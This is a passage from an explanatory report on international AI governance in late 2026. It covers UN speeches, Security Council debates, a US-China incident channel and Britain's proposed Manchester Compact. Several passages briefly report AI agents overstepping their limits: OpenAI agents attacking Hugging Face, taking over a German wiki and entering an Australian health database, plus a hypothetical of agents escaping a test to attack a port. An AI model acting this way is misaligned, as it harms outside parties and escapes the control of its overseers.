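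The administration had set out a more positive case in June. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He offered other countries "innovation sovereignty", in which a country would measure its independence by whether it could contribute to the next breakthrough. It would do so through partnerships among free-market economies, without trying to build every part of the technology at home. This could appeal to a government that wants American chips and models more than a vote on safety rules, but that government would depend on American companies and have little say in how they build their systems.

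*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the White House and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that American AI development must accelerate without ground rules from governments. This isolation matters much less for AI than it would in an Assembly vote, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all American and other governments can't regulate what happens inside their laboratories.

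### What other governments wanted

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements to the Assembly that week, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. The main concerns were control, accountability and fair access.

Two presidents of European Union countries supported stronger controls for different reasons. Emmanuel Macron of France wanted governments to act at once to protect children and young people. Alexander Stubb of Finland called AI the most consequential technology in human history and said that people "can and should be in the driver's seat". He saw a choice between competing, cooperating and slowing down, and preferred cooperating. Guterres would not treat cooperating and slowing down as separate options, since he thinks countries need to cooperate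 before any of them can safely slow down.

European governments also have an economic reason to want common rules. If other countries adopted rules like those in the EU's AI Act, European companies would no longer face stricter requirements at home than their competitors do, and foreign companies would have less reason to avoid Europe.

Xi Jinping skipped the Assembly but began a state visit to Washington the next day. He said there that China and the United States had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that countries should work together and give development and security equal weight. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarizes China's position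 there as a call for shared global governance.

China wanted development to have equal weight, so it was not asking for a slowdown either. It also has practical reasons to prefer the UN, although its diplomats do not put it this way. The United States can restrict sales of advanced chips to China without other countries' approval. In a UN forum, China could argue that such restrictions hold back development, and it would find support among developing countries that also want better access to the technology.

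Developing countries have reason to worry that others will write AI rules that assume conditions they do not have. According to a United Nations transcript, a speaker at another UN meeting said that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, took no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. The speaker added that 5G mobile networks reached 70 per cent of people in the Asia-Pacific region in 2025 but only 12 per cent in Africa, and that Africa attracted 3 per cent of the world's investment in data centres in 2024.

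The speaker concluded that "interoperability must not mean regulatory uniformity", meaning that countries should be able to recognise one another's rules without all having the same ones. For example, if a common safety standard required every hospital that uses AI to send its records to a monitoring centre in real time, a country with patchy networks could not comply, and its patients might lose a useful diagnostic program. This is a strong objection to identical rules for everyone who uses AI, but a weaker one to rules for the handful of companies that build frontier systems, because few of the 118 countries have such a company.

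### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September and used it to call a meeting on AI the day after the speech. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council, which deals with threats to peace, because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

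The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, came close to endorsing responsible pacing. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he said that AI's capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged countries to write rules together within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary wanted governments to make sure AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and to prepare better for accidents.

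Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, replied that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His position was slightly softer than the total rejection Klare recorded a year earlier, because he now accepted that countries would talk about AI but objected to the talks leading to rules.

Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said each state should decide how. He wanted any international dialogue to be inclusive, held between governments and run by consensus, which would give every participant a veto. Two of the Council's permanent members therefore opposed international control of AI.

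The Council also heard from Yoshua Bengio of the Scientific Panel and from the heads of three companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Amodei saying that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

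Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists what each of them asked for. Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Developers would have to produce that evidence before training begins, which is earlier than most proposals for regulation would require. This would be very demanding, given the lack of reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. Altman did not say who would judge the evidence.

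Amodei asked for agreements on narrow subjects that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as three major threats. He wanted international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design.

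Delangue was the most sceptical about the tone of the debate. He warned against science-fiction imagery and describing AI as if it were human. This could be taken as criticism of Guterres, who had spoken the day before of "killer robots" and agents "going rogue". Delangue thought the greatest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers, a few companies or a few countries have systems that nobody else can match. He recommended more open-source AI so that more people could defend themselves.

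All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents and disagreed mainly about how public it should be. Bengio asked for a shared definition of an incident and a common way to report one. Amodei wanted countries to notify each other of incidents that affect global security. Altman wanted a quick and accurate system for classifying incidents, with secure channels for warning governments and the operators of critical infrastructure. Delangue wanted companies to publish full "agent traces", the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Publishing them would help outside researchers find the cause of an incident, but a trace of a successful attack would also show others how to repeat it. A sensible system would probably send the trace to the victims and security experts first, and publish it once they had repaired the flaw.

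The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed an incident that showed why countries might want such a system. An OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, the Center on International Cooperation reports.

### The US-China incident channel

Of Guterres's requests, his call for leading AI countries to share information about safety risks was the quickest to be matched by practical steps, but that work had started before the speech. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 20 September that Washington had proposed a way for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Slodkowski. The proposal came out of negotiations on a US-China AI dialogue. American and Chinese officials had also discussed AI during trade talks, in exchanges that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related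 issues* (2026) calls candid, in-depth and constructive.

Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their summit in Washington, which ended on 25 September. The Chinese list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has one item on AI. Under this item, the two countries will hold an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits and set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The next exchange in the dialogue is due in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. None of the eight items deals with AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

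The White House added that both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Stan (2026) also reports this in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote on the last day of the summit that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. China and the US announced their new AI safety channel in separate statements, which commit them to less than a signed text would. The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on crisis management and regular contact between officials could make relations more stable.

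The channel is consistent with Trump's speech to the Assembly, in which he rejected a "globalist scheme". It is an arrangement between two governments that gives no power to the UN or to any other country, and either government can stop using it at any time. It also requires much less of them than aggressive joint action would. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it very hard for them to "take aggressive action together".

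If an American company's agents escaped during a test and attacked computers at a Chinese port, Chinese officials could easily mistake this for an attack by the American government. A quick message explaining that the agents had escaped and how to stop them could prevent retaliation and limit the damage. But the company would probably know first, so the channel would work only if companies told their own government quickly. They might not, given that OpenAI had kept quiet about its agents' takeover of a German wiki.

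The governments also have to decide which incidents to report. Officials may miss an important alert among many others if the threshold is low, but if it is high, each side may wait to learn how serious an incident is and send the warning too late. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November, when the talks were still due, that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

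A channel between the United States and China would also do little for other countries. Neither government would have to use it to warn Australia if another AI agent got into an Australian database. Guterres wanted the leading powers to start and other countries to join, but the summit's statements include no plan to extend the channel.

### Common tests and safeguards

On 10 November, Bessent said in a speech in New York that the planned dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). This was the closest either government had come to Guterres's request for cooperation on testing. Discussing how to assess models is still far from testing them together, but the two countries have to agree on what a test should look for before they can run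 one jointly.

The phrase "before deployment" could leave a gap, because a test just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

Common safeguards are harder for Washington to accept, because the United States and China would both have to limit what their companies do. The administration objects mainly to who makes the rules, so it could support a safeguard in a deal with Beijing and oppose the same one at the UN. That leaves some room for the narrow agreements Amodei suggested, since neither government wants terrorists to make biological weapons with AI, and neither would lose much by banning that use.

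### Guterres's remarks to the Security Council on 24 November

Guterres returned to the Security Council on 24 November for a debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. He repeated his requests for common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods of verifying risks and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He again cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as models for holding AI companies to account.

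Aviation is a useful model for AI because it has a procedure for investigating accidents that involve several countries. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and registered the aircraft can take part. Under a similar rule for AI, Australia could have led an inquiry into the agent that entered its health database, with American officials taking part. A country that builds no advanced AI would have a way to get answers from a company that had harmed it. Guterres did not propose this, but it would fit his demand that companies be held accountable.

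He described three dangers to peace, according to Xinhua, the first of which was AI in war. States and armed groups can now use algorithms that help choose targets, and he warned that the same capabilities could worsen risks in cyberspace, outer space and the life sciences. He called the possible integration of AI with nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe". As long as nuclear weapons exist, he said, humans alone must decide whether to use them.

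Guterres's rule on nuclear weapons would not settle how much AI may influence the person who decides. A president warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond. If a program has already classified the warning as real and recommended a response, the president still decides but may have no time to question the recommendation. Human control therefore requires enough time and independent information to disagree with the program.

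The second danger Guterres named was falsehood. "Parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace," he said, and he asked technology companies to detect campaigns that spread lies and incite violence. The third was an uncontrolled race, driven by commercial interests and rivalry between states. He said the rush for critical minerals and data centres' use of energy and water were already causing tension within communities and between countries.

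In Xinhua's account of the speech, he did not call AI an existential threat. He used his strongest word, "catastrophe", about nuclear command, and used "uncontrolled" to describe the competition to build AI, not machines that people could no longer stop. This wording suited a Council meeting on conflict, whose members can agree that AI may cause or worsen wars without first settling whether it could end humanity.

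### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told business leaders during the Assembly's high-level week that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI, Borenstein reports. He also said that "AI for good" would be the main focus of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

On 30 November Burnham made the plan more specific and urgent. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on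 AI.

The first three parts of the Compact overlap with what Guterres wanted, and its "independent checks" could become a version of his independent oversight, depending on who did the checking. The Compact also has a government with a reason to pursue it and a fixed period in which to do so, which Guterres's framework lacked.

The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the European Union, and its roughly twenty participants can negotiate faster than the Assembly's 193. But although the African Union is a member, most developing countries have no seat of their own, so the Compact could repeat the exclusion Guterres had complained about. The G20 also does not make binding law, and it works by consensus, so Trump could prevent an agreement by refusing to join it. He could also accept general principles on human control but remove the independent checks.

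Britain had not yet accepted such duties in its own law. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Waiting would spare British companies from rules that companies elsewhere don't follow. But other governments could make the same argument, and then none would go first. A British law requiring independent checks would also give the negotiators a working example.

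The plan comes closest so far to the summit that Guterres said in September would make sense "at the right moment". Guterres wanted companies to take part as well as governments, but Burnham has not yet shown how an agreement between governments would bind companies.

### The status of each request in early December

The table covers what Guterres asked for on 22 September. An entry in the right-hand column does not mean that governments acted because of his speech.

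| Request | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share information about safety risks | Partly adopted. The United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, but its rules were not public in mid-November. |
| Cooperate on testing and evaluation | Proposed. Bessent put the assessment of advanced models on the agenda for talks with China. |
| Work towards common safeguards | Proposed. Burnham wants the G20 to agree on principles; the United States opposes global governance of AI. |
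| Pace AI development responsibly | Disputed. France supported the idea in the Security Council; the United States argued against a pause. |
| Create a risk management framework with independent oversight | Proposed. Guterres was still asking for it on 24 November; Burnham's Compact would include independent checks. |
| Share AI's benefits with developing countries | Supported in many speeches. Guterres still warned of an "AI divide" in November. |
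| Protect children from unregulated systems | Supported by Macron. Guterres had proposed a detailed pledge in July. |
| Ban killer robots | Not achieved. Guterres was still urging states to start treaty negotiations on 24 November. |

As UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want* notes, the Assembly established the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025. That was more than a year before the speech, so neither is a response to it. Because the Assembly established them, neither depends on Guterres remaining Secretary-General. Both have work scheduled for 2027. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, an account of the Geneva session, mentions a UN meeting in May at which countries should turn broad ideas into practical ones.

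The framework will be more vulnerable after Guterres leaves on 31 December, because he has been its main advocate and no institution yet has the job of drafting it. His successor will have the power to convene governments but no duty to use it for AI. The Security Council recommends each Secretary-General to the General Assembly, and any permanent member can veto a candidate, so nobody can take the job if the United States or China objects. A successor could think it wiser to keep the American government talking about incidents than to ask it again for independent oversight.

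Guterres told the Assembly in September that he would "never, ever give up" standing up for the values of the UN Charter. He can still speak about AI after his term ends on 31 December, but he will no longer be able to bring governments together as Secretary-General.
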